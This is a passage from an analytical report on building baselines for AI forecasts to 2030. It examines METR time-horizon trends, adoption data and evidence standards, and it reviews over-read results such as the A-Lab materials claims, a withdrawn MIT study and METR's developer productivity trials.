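METR fits an exponential, which assumes a constant doubling time. In 2025 it compared this with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which speeds up without limit, and the exponential fitted much better. The LessWrong reanalysis tried four curves on the newer data: steady doubling, two kinds of accelerating growth, and growth that levels off. All four fitted the past almost equally well, but their forecasts differ, and the one that levels off almost never reaches one-month tasks. A METR researcher objected that data back to 2019 would rule out some of the curves, but adding those years hardly changed how well they fitted.

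Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth is slowing. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's task lengths for 15 leading models up to November 2025. Growth on such a curve is nearly exponential at first and slows after a midpoint, which their fit placed on 6 June 2025. The average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. As they partly acknowledge, this comparison is biased towards the S-curve, because they fitted it to the task lengths themselves, where the few largest values dominate, while METR fits the logarithms.

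METR objects to S-curves because the early part looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Later measurements support the objection. An S-curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. METR's figures for the leading models just before and after the June 2025 midpoint were 94 and 138 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to five hours. Opus 4.6 was well above that within months, even on the lower figure of seven hours.

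Ge and colleagues also propose a model that multiplies progress on basic language models by progress on reasoning. It puts the midpoint of basic progress in November 2024 and the midpoint of reasoning progress in June 2026. METR's series can't test this, because its values became unreliable a month earlier. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to replace them with their own.

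Steady doubling is still the natural choice for a baseline, since every other curve adds a turning point or an acceleration that the writer must defend separately. Forecasts are especially sensitive to the assumed acceleration. METR cites a timelines model from AI Futures, which also published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress. In that model, changing only how quickly the doublings shorten can shift the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

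### The measure

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, using a technique from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts recent growth at about 15 points a year, and its figures up to September 2026 give about 14. Over the same 1,679 days, those rates add 69 and 64 points.

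This looks far more stable than the range for time horizons, but the scales are different. Progress that multiplies the time horizon only adds points to the index, so the same uncertainty looks smaller on the index. Index points also don't correspond to any unit outside the index, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe as a tradeoff of combining so many benchmarks. As a result, nobody can say what a system 65 points higher could do. In a baseline, the index is useful for checking whether the pace is changing, but much less useful for describing 2030.

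A baseline about the economy also needs a measure of use. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI. According to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and in *AI and Employment* (2026) by the economist Alex Tabarrok, the share answering yes rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. Both figures come from the same question, which matters because a change of wording can raise the share even when firms' use of AI hasn't changed.

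Eight months is a short series, and here too the forecast depends on the choice of curve. By the author's arithmetic, adding half a percentage point a month gives 45 per cent of firms in June 2030, while continuing the proportional growth gives about 72 per cent. An S-curve capped at 100 per cent and fitted through the same two values gives about 55 per cent. The survey also counts a firm once whether one employee uses a chatbot or the firm uses AI to run half the business, so the amount of use could be growing much faster than the share of firms.

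At METR's rate since 2023, task lengths would have grown more than threefold during those eight months. A baseline can continue both trends. Present rates would then lead to a 2030 in which AI systems do very long software tasks while roughly half of American firms still don't use AI. A writer who assumes that adoption will catch up with capability is adding a change of pace that needs its own justification.

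### A long series or a recent one?

The argument for a long series is that it averages out errors. The researcher who wrote METR's note on limitations considers the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, more important than the value for any particular model. Whether GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of half a second or three seconds makes little difference to a slope measured over such a wide range. Over shorter spans, noise dominates. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that METR's confidence intervals for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially, even though the post considers the later model obviously better. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell.

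The doubling time since 2024 is particularly uncertain. The estimate fell from 109 days on METR's old tasks to 89 on the new ones, mostly because the new tasks changed the estimates for individual models. Extending the trend to 2030 from the same 320 minutes gives about 230,000 hours with a 109-day doubling time, less than a tenth of the 2.7 million hours with an 89-day one.

Some of the speed may also come from how the scale works. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI, and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute ones. They don't dispute that growth has been exponential, but they conclude that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models were moving through this easier range in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a time horizon of about 6 minutes, so more than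 two of the nearly six doublings between it and Opus 4.5 were in the easier range.

The argument for a recent series is that developers changed how they build AI. If training models to reason has permanently sped up progress, an average that includes the years of GPT-2 describes conditions that have ended. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), acknowledged that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling it required to count as an acceleration. The two measures are better evidence together than either is alone, because they differ and sped up at about the same time. However, as *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, the break came some months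 before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

A real change of pace can still be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* accepts the faster rate but expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, takes up a large share of computing power. The OECD expected the same limit for reasoning training.

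One way to decide is to test whether the trend has a break. Statisticians fit one straight line to the logarithms of the data, then fit separate lines before and after each possible date, and find the date where the split reduces the error most. *TasteVal* (2026), a study that compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, uses this method and finds a clear break in its own series. It requires at least three models on each side of the break, so it can't detect a change that began with the last release or two. Trying every date and keeping the best makes a chance split look more convincing than it is, so the study repeats the search on resampled data when estimating the new rate's uncertainty.

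A more demanding test is to estimate the growth rates from earlier data and see which better predicts later values. METR's 2025 paper gave two doubling times, about seven months for the whole series and about four months for the period since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. By the author's arithmetic, the seven-month rate predicts 157 minutes for late November 2025 and the four-month rate predicts 283. METR measured 320, with a confidence interval that starts just above 157. For early February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, the two rates predict 3.4 and 7.1 hours, and METR's two figures were 12 and 7.2 hours. The four-month rate was closer both times, but the test covers only one year and starts from an uncertain estimate.

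A rate measured over a short period can depend heavily on the newest point. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled every 113 days. Without Opus 4.5, the series ends at GPT-5 and the doubling time falls to 89 days. If both rates are extended to mid-2030, the projected time horizons differ by a factor of about fifteen. Rates for longer periods are steadier. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on METR's results up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023, close to the January values.

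METR documents the practice of reporting several periods side by side. The OECD varies the pace between its scenarios but bases the software baseline on the seven-month rate alone. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend publishing sensitivity analyses, comparing predictions with outcomes and relying on several imperfect indicators instead of one. They also describe the field's forecasting methods as immature.

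The rate since 2023 looks like the best description of the present pace, because newer data still fit it and it is close to the rate that gave the best predictions. But that doesn't mean a baseline should continue it unchanged to 2030. If the rate lasts until the end of 2026 and then returns to the long-run one, the task length for mid-2030 is about 4,100 hours, and if it lasts a year longer, about 7,700. These figures, again the author's own calculations, equal two to four years of one person's work, far beyond any task METR has. A writer could give "more than one month" for 2030, as the OECD does above its limit, and lose very little. The doubling times would still be useful for the next year or so, when a new measurement with longer tasks could prove them wrong.

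## When does an experimental result count as an established shift?

Much of the evidence about AI consists of single striking results, with no past rate of change to extrapolate. Someone writing a baseline for 2030 has to decide whether to include such a result and how firmly to word it. Writers on foresight have discussed this problem since the 1970s, although they worried mainly about organisations noticing a change too late.

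### Weak signals

Igor Ansoff, a scholar of business strategy, made "weak signals" a standard term with a 1975 article, *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*. The 1973 oil crisis had surprised large companies even though warnings had circulated beforehand. Ansoff saw that events would overtake managers who waited for information good enough to plan with, but that early information was too vague to support a plan. He proposed that firms match their response to how much they knew. Managers who only sensed a threat could watch more closely, those who knew its source could make the firm more flexible, and those with a concrete picture of it could commit money to a specific response.

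Graham Molitor, an American forecaster of public policy, described in the same decade how an issue comes to wide attention. Isolated events come first. Experts and advocates then name the problem, specialist journals and later newspapers write about it, organisations campaign on it, and finally governments legislate, a few of them before the rest. Someone who follows the specialist literature can therefore see some laws coming years ahead. AI results fit this sequence less well, because a demonstration can go from a company's blog to the front pages in a day, before anyone else has tried to repeat it. Heavy coverage is therefore poor evidence that a result is sound.

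A common objection to this approach, made by Pierre Rossel and other later writers, is that an event becomes a signal only when an observer connects it with some possible change. The futures researcher Elina Hiltunen made interpretation one of the three dimensions of what she calls a "future sign". If an AI system builds a working phone app in an afternoon, one observer might take this as a sign that programmers will lose their jobs, while another might expect app stores to fill up with software that nobody wants. The event alone isn't enough to determine which of them is right.

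The objection seems correct, but some interpretations are still better than others. Once an observer writes an interpretation down as a claim, other people can check it against data such as counts of programmers' jobs or app downloads. A useful note about a signal therefore includes the change the signal might indicate and the next observation that would support that interpretation.

### Six kinds of evidence

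How much a writer can claim depends on the kind of evidence behind a result. The scale below is the author's own.

| Evidence | What a baseline may assert | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | The result is possible under the stated conditions | "One study found" |
| Independent replication | The result doesn't depend on one team | "Several groups have found" |
| A measured series | A direction and a rate, on that measure | "Has risen since 2024 on this test" |
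| A trial in ordinary working conditions | An effect in places like the one studied | "At one firm" |
| Wide use | The practice has spread | "Is now common" |
| An effect in aggregate data | A change in a whole sector or economy | "Has raised output in this sector since 2025" |

Any statement of a result from a single demonstration has to include the test conditions. For example, the OECD reports a test of AI on work from 44 occupations in which expert graders rated the AI's output as good as a person's or better in 47.6 per cent of cases, and it specifies that the tasks were digital and precisely specified. Without those qualifiers, the result turns into the claim that AI does half of professional work as well as people, which the test did not measure.

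Replication is most convincing when the second team uses a different method. A measured series, such as METR's time horizons, is the first kind of evidence that gives a baseline a rate to extend. A workplace trial adds difficulties that tests usually leave out, such as old code, unclear instructions and colleagues who have to approve the result. Wide use shows that people have taken up a practice, but they may be wrong about its benefits. Aggregate data can support the broadest claims, but changes in them are the hardest to attribute to AI because interest rates and hiring plans also affect the figures.

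A technology can be widely adopted before trials have established its effects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google report that put the adoption of AI among software developers at 90 per cent in 2025. At that time, trials were still producing conflicting results on whether AI made developers faster. Wide use doesn't imply that such questions have been answered, so a writer has to look for each kind of evidence separately.

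Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND study, divide the arrival of an AI capability into three stages:

- Capability existence is the first time that a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
- Operational deployment is the point at which widely used products or workflows include the capability.
- Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

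Demonstrations, replications and measured series are evidence that a capability exists. Wide use is evidence of deployment, and aggregate data are evidence of transformation. A workplace trial falls between existence and deployment because it shows that a capability holds up in ordinary work, but only in one place.

However, the RAND stages describe what has happened, which may be more than outsiders can show with the six kinds of evidence. A capability may exist for months inside a laboratory before anyone else can test it. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that controlled tests can always confirm the broad capabilities that cause the most concern.

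They use the division to explain why experts seem to disagree. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages. A single baseline can include both claims if it supports each with its own evidence.

The gap between stages is hard to estimate from history. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, since cloud services can distribute software almost at once and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They add that sufficiently capable systems might speed up their own deployment. But electricity's long delay came between adoption and productivity gains, so ChatGPT's fast adoption doesn't show that productivity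 gains will follow quickly.

### What the tests leave out

Both government-level scenario sets state limits on what their test results show. GO-Science says that METR's data are a useful sign of rapid progress in structured fields where success is easy to verify, such as software engineering, but that they don't directly measure messier kinds of mental work or determine how fast people adopt AI. It therefore describes its high-capability scenarios as informed assumptions that draw on several sources.

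GO-Science also built this caution into the structure of its scenarios. In its 2023 set, it treated job loss as part of AI adoption. After peer reviewers commented, the team made labour displacement a separate critical uncertainty, to distinguish how widely people use AI from how it affects their jobs. In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but people stay involved in most of them and many new jobs appear.

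The caution is less visible in the claims that the scenarios share. In both scenarios where progress slows, AI systems are writing nearly all code by 2030. Including a claim in even the slowest scenarios implies that it is close to certain, so it needs stronger evidence than a claim that appears only in the fastest one.

The OECD discusses the weaknesses of benchmarks in an annex. Test questions can end up in a model's training data, so the model scores well by remembering answers. Developers can also tune a model to a well-known benchmark without training it on the questions, and the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. Most benchmarks are also narrow and leave out long tasks, tasks whose results are hard to verify (such as teaching a student), tasks with an unclear goal, and tasks that change as the work goes on.

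These gaps probably cause baselines that rely on benchmarks to overstate how broad progress has been. The OECD expects faster progress on abilities that are easy to measure, because developers can train models directly against the measurement. The gains still appear to be real, since the OECD also notes progress on newer tests of long and interactive tasks, and on platforms where people compare two systems' answers.

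Test results and user judgments can also conflict. The OECD reports that GPT-5 scored 99.6 per cent on competition mathematics questions, while the earlier GPT-4o scored 42 per cent, but that people comparing the two models' answers did not prefer GPT-5. Some experts suggested that most users never ask for competition mathematics. Users had also complained about GPT-5's colder tone. The scores support a claim about mathematics, but a claim that AI became much more useful to the public in 2025 would need evidence from users.

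### AI and software

Researchers have studied AI in software development with nearly every kind of evidence on the scale. He et al. summarise the earlier trials. In controlled experiments, developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI. A METR trial with experienced open-source developers found that they worked 19 per cent slower with early-2025 tools, and a public-sector study found no significant change. A careful writer could conclude that "several experiments have found that AI speeds up isolated programming tasks, but results from ordinary work conflict".

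He and colleagues then followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, and merging adds it to the product. Submitted pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The company's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose 2.31-fold.

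AI may not have caused all of this. To isolate its effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and used colleagues' output in the same months to remove changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46 per cent at the level of use in April 2026 (a combined effect of 0.38 in logarithms, where e^0.38 is about 1.46). About 12 per cent came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up with continued use.

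Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The simplest model puts the average effect of adoption at 42 per cent. Two stricter methods put it at about 14 and 18 per cent (the author's conversions), and neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and his colleagues argue that the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with use. They are confident about the direction of the effect but much less sure of its size.

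The company was also unusually favourable to AI. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and many of its code collections were new. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain that was not statistically significant. The researchers call their results an upper bound rather than an industry average.

Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Much of the burden fell on the people who check code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed dropped from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person dropped from about 39 to 21 per cent. The rate at which developers reversed changes stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues did not measure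 the value of the added code.

The study found that developers at one software company with unlimited AI tools submitted about twice as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, and researchers attribute an increase of roughly 50% to AI. This doesn't support the claim that "AI has doubled programmers' productivity", because the study covers only one firm, the number of pull requests isn't a direct measure of productivity, and researchers attribute only part of the increase to AI.

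In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) cover many more people and follow the work through to release. They studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of releases, or published versions of software, by 30 per cent.

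The 180 per cent increase in commits and the 30 per cent increase in releases are not quite comparable. Agents that work alone can't publish a release directly, so the researchers counted their effect on releases as zero. If those agents are also left out of the commit figure, the increase in commits is about 145 per cent by the author's arithmetic, still nearly five times the increase in releases. The average also hides differences between tools, since releases rose by 29 per cent among users of Anthropic's Claude Code but hardly at all among users of the two rival agents.

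Demirer and colleagues explain the falling gains with a "weak link" model. Each step of production combines the output of the previous step with human effort, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. From the autocomplete results, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that the two have to grow almost in step, and a weight of about 0.75 on the previous step's output. If everything starts at 1 and human effort stays there, the standard function of this type gives (the author filled in the values):

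output of the next step = (0.75 × x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here x is the output of the previous step. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times their old level. From this, the formula gives a 54 per cent rise in the number of files changed, and the researchers measured 51 per cent. Applying it four more times, through commits, pull requests, projects and releases, gives a 9 per cent rise in releases, and they measured 10 per cent. The next step's output can't exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, times its old level, however large x becomes, until people do more work or AI takes over some of that step too.

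Newer agents have begun to do the latter. Agents that work alongside developers raised the number of files changed by 187 per cent, far above that ceiling, because they help with several steps at once. A baseline should therefore not assume that today's ratio of code to releases will hold until 2030. The model is also highly simplified, as its builders acknowledge.

Demirer and colleagues next looked at whether people used the extra software. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, while new apps on Google's Play Store recovered only modestly from a long decline. In all three stores, total use of each month's new apps in their first three months was flat or falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months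 rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

The new apps may be worse, or users may have no more attention to give them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also cover barely a year of the newest tools and leave out software that companies build for their own use. A baseline could read: "Developers who adopted AI tools wrote far more code and released somewhat more software. New apps have multiplied in some stores since 2025, but their total early use has not risen."

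A summary from MIT's Sloan business school states the app store result more strongly than the paper does. It attributes the increase in new apps to the adoption of AI tools, but the paper's evidence is that the two happened at about the same time, and the researchers say they can't fully separate higher productivity from demand for AI-related apps. A scenario writer who relied on the summary would adopt a causal claim that the data don't fully support.

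The two studies agree that AI users submit more code and that human checking limits what comes of it, but they explain the growing gains differently. He and colleagues find that output rises as developers accumulate experience with AI, although they can't separate this effect from the arrival of better models. Demirer and colleagues think better models are the main cause, because the effects follow the dates of major model releases. The cause matters for a baseline because gains from practice would continue for a while among existing users even if AI stopped improving, while gains from better models depend on the capability trend.

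Estimates of how widely developers use AI depend heavily on what researchers count. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, over 70 per cent of developers said they used AI daily. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier trained to recognise AI-written Python functions instead of relying on self-reports. Demirer and colleagues counted public commits that carry Claude Code's signature, which passed 5 per cent of the total in early 2026. That figure surely understates AI use as a whole, because it covers one tool and developers often commit AI-written code under their own names. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried a label attributing them to AI.

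The use of AI in programming, and the larger volume of code that comes with it, count as an established shift because independent studies confirm them and they are visible in ordinary work. A matching rise in the software people use does not count as one. It is therefore safe to write that most developers now use AI, but not yet that AI now writes most software.

### Where the other signals go

A result that isn't ready for the baseline can still be used elsewhere in a scenario set, and its place depends on how much of the future it would change. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. If other firms did the same and quality held up, human review would delay releases less, and releases might catch up with code. That would change only one link in the baseline, so the result suits a variant, like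 those in which the OECD lets a single ability lag behind.

If AI systems could do most AI research themselves, the pace of everything else would change, so evidence of that ability belongs in a separate scenario of faster progress. Sarma and colleagues recommend naming in advance the observations that would force planners to revise their assumptions. They suggest AI completing multi-week software projects without human help, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

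Results that are too new or too ambiguous for either can go on a watch list. The flat use of new apps is a good candidate. Its entry might include the finding that use had not risen by early 2026, a date for a yearly check, and a threshold for moving the claim into the baseline, such as a rise lasting twelve months in at least two stores. This threshold is illustrative, but without some threshold and a date, nobody will know when to take an item off the list.

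### The cost of waiting

Requiring strong evidence can make a baseline lag behind real changes. A planner who waited for electricity to appear in the productivity figures would have left it out of the baseline for a generation. The delay is shorter for studies of AI, but it still matters over a five-year horizon. Both software studies include data from 2026, after the OECD's evidence cut-off of October 2025.

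One answer is to match the evidence to the claim, much as Ansoff matched the response to the state of knowledge. Sarma and colleagues apply this idea to policy, recommending that security measures respond to new capabilities, because a dangerous capability can do harm before it spreads, while workforce policy can respond to observed changes in jobs and productivity. A baseline can include the claim that AI systems can find serious flaws in software as soon as independent testers confirm it with good tests. The claim that AI has reduced the number of programming jobs requires employment figures, however well AI performs on tests.

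This answers the objection for claims about the present, but a baseline also has to describe 2030, for which no figures exist. The writer has to assume how quickly use and output will grow as AI becomes more capable. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, and it lists what could prevent this, such as legal barriers and limited access. The assumption may be wrong, but readers can see it and change it.

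Evidence about AI's capabilities arrives before evidence about its economic effects, so a baseline that matches proof to claims will contain much more about the first than the second. Readers may take this gap as a forecast that AI won't affect the economy. Where the data are missing, the writer should say so in the scenario itself: "By early 2026, new apps had not attracted more total use, and it was too early to tell whether they would."

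## Which AI results have been over-read, and why?

Forecasters who took several widely cited AI results at face value would have built misleading baselines. Two of the results made AI look better at discovering new materials than anyone had shown. Three others, on programming, laboratory biology and company projects, could lead readers to conclude that AI gives little or no help. Some were faulty, and others were sound, but people concluded much more from them than they supported.

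### Forty-three new materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. The team reported that in 17 days the lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, or 43 with a little human help. They had taken the targets from databases of computed materials and checked them against predictions by Google DeepMind, so the result seemed to show that computers could predict new materials and robots could then make them.

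For each target, a machine-learning model trained on published recipes proposes up to five ways to make it, and another model sets the temperature. Robotic arms mix the ingredients, heat them in a furnace, grind up the product and take it to an X-ray machine. The atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks, which software uses to identify the materials in the sample. If less than half of the sample is the target, another algorithm proposes a new recipe. The A-Lab tried about 350 recipes, and roughly 30 per cent of them produced their target.

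The weak step was identifying the materials. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. Much of their case depends on a simplification in the databases, which list each element in its own fixed places in the crystal. In real samples, similar elements often share places at random. An ordered version of a compound may be new even when the disordered version has been known for years, and if the two elements scatter X-rays alike, the versions' X-ray patterns can be impossible to tell apart. Leeman and colleagues think two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. Other samples fitted known compounds, or mixtures of them, better than they fitted the target. Three were real compounds that other chemists had reported too recently to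 appear in the A-Lab's data.

They also argue that a good match with the target is never enough to show that a new material was made. A chemist who heats X, Y and Z to make XYZ has to rule out XY, XZ, YZ and leftover ingredients. The main database of known inorganic crystals has about 200,000 entries, so a known material will often explain the pattern equally well.

The OECD cites this reanalysis as a warning that some widely reported AI discoveries turn out to be flawed or overstated. But its report includes no evidence from after October 2025, and the dispute continued. In 2026 the A-Lab team published an *Author Correction*. After re-examining the X-ray patterns by hand, they stood by 36 of 40 identifications and called the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which reduced the totals from 41 and 58 to 40 and 57. They explained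 that by "novel" they had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, no longer has the word in its title.

The A-Lab could be right about 36 materials and still have discovered nothing new, partly because the corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces the target or a partly disordered version of it, and that material may be one chemists already know. There is also a dispute about what the A-Lab made. Leeman and colleagues think it misidentified most of its products, while the A-Lab team say that each of the 36 diffraction patterns fits satisfactorily only if the target is present. Reviewers examined the team's reanalysis before the journal published it. The OECD's statement that the project found no new materials still looks right, but its statement that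 most of the structures were misidentified is now disputed.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review written after the correction, concludes that the record supports automated synthesis guided by X-ray results. A baseline scenario could have claimed about that much in December 2023, by saying that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, ran hundreds of syntheses in 17 days and reportedly made most of its targets. It should not have extrapolated from 41 materials in 17 days to say that AI now discovers nearly 900 new materials a year. Calling the A-Lab a failure would also be an over-reading, since nobody disputes that the robots ran the experiments.

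### A 44 per cent gain in discovery

A year after the A-Lab paper, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". The paper compared teams with and without an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, it claimed that teams with AI produced 44 per cent more new materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and came up with 17 per cent more product innovations.

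This looked like ideal evidence to a scenario writer because it came from ordinary work at a real company and seemed to follow AI's effect from the laboratory to the product. The paper spread quickly even though no journal had published it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both referred to it.

MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledged in a footnote, came to doubt the research and took their concerns to the university. On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper was affecting projections of what AI would do for science, even though no journal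 had published it.

MIT kept the findings of its review confidential, citing student privacy laws, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong with the data. The study can't be used as evidence in either direction, so a writer who replaced "44 per cent more materials" with "no gain" would be making another unsupported claim.

In early 2025, a writer could accurately have said that "an unpublished study of one company reports large gains". That wording limits how widely the result applies, but it doesn't protect against unsound data, and the same writer might still have put the 44 per cent into a calculation. A better precaution is to set the study aside and see what else supports the claim. For materials discovery, the A-Lab was one apparent source of support, but Leeman and colleagues had challenged its discoveries eight months before Toner-Rodgers posted his paper. The A-Lab study also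 counted powders made by robots, while his counted the output of human researchers, so neither could have confirmed the other. A baseline could safely have included only the claim that AI tools might speed up the search for materials, by an amount nobody had yet established.

### Slower with AI, then perhaps faster

Evidence that AI doesn't help can be over-read in the same way. The best-known case is the METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The trial was careful, and the problem was mostly how people used its result.

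For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of about five years. The programmers listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that job. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The trial covered 246 jobs, which took two hours on average.

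The researchers defined the effect of AI as:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A strength of this design is that each task was defined before it was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so the task stayed the same and only the time it took could change. A study that counts lines of code or pull requests can record a gain when AI has only made the code longer or split the same work into smaller pull requests.

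S came out at +19 per cent, with a confidence interval from +2 to +39. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20. Experts in economics and machine learning, who saw the design in advance, had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 per cent. Even the direction of the effect surprised everyone. (Taking 19 per cent longer means finishing about 16 per cent fewer jobs per hour, since 1/1.19 is 0.84, so "19 per cent less productive" is slightly wrong as well.)

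Becker and colleagues wrote that their result did not imply that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would fail to speed up the same programmers on the same projects. They noted that the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had very high standards, that the programmers knew them extremely well, and that fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before.

The details still changed as others repeated them. In a passage about using AI to develop AI, the OECD describes the trial's participants as "experienced AI developers". They were experienced in their own open-source projects but had only moderate experience with AI. The OECD's description makes the trial look like direct evidence about AI research, which it was not. The OECD also cites trials that found gains of 26 and 30 per cent, so its argument doesn't depend on this one.

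METR started a new experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but METR (2026) reported problems with it the following February. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in time was −18 per cent for the returning programmers (interval −38 to +9) and −4 per cent for the new ones (interval −15 to +9). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the numbers unreliable for other reasons too.

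The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some programmers declined to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One told METR about avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while waiting, also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

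The people and tasks missing from the data are probably those AI helps most, so METR thinks the estimates understate the true gain. It believes AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

People have misread this result in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, noticed posts presenting it as proof of an 18 per cent productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that the new experiment left the estimate for the original group "essentially unchanged". This seems to be a misreading of the sign, because the estimate changed from 19 per cent slower to 18 per cent faster.

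The author roughly calculates that the swing is a little over two standard errors if the two estimates are independent, which is more than chance would usually produce. But the tools, the pay and the mix of jobs had all changed, and six of the original sixteen programmers had dropped out, so this calculation can't be used to work out how much of the swing was due to better AI.

In July 2025, METR reported that experienced programmers in one trial, working on large projects they knew well, took about 19 per cent longer with early-2025 AI tools. A baseline scenario could accurately cite that result, but should not have used it to project 2030. By February 2026, METR thought the situation had probably changed.

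One finding from the first trial may hold up longer. The programmers believed AI had cut their time by a fifth, when it had added almost that much. A baseline that takes its productivity gains from user surveys therefore needs other evidence, however many people responded.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory biology, a concern for governments worried about amateurs making dangerous organisms. The trial had 153 participants, used AI models from mid-2025, and found no significant difference on its main measure.

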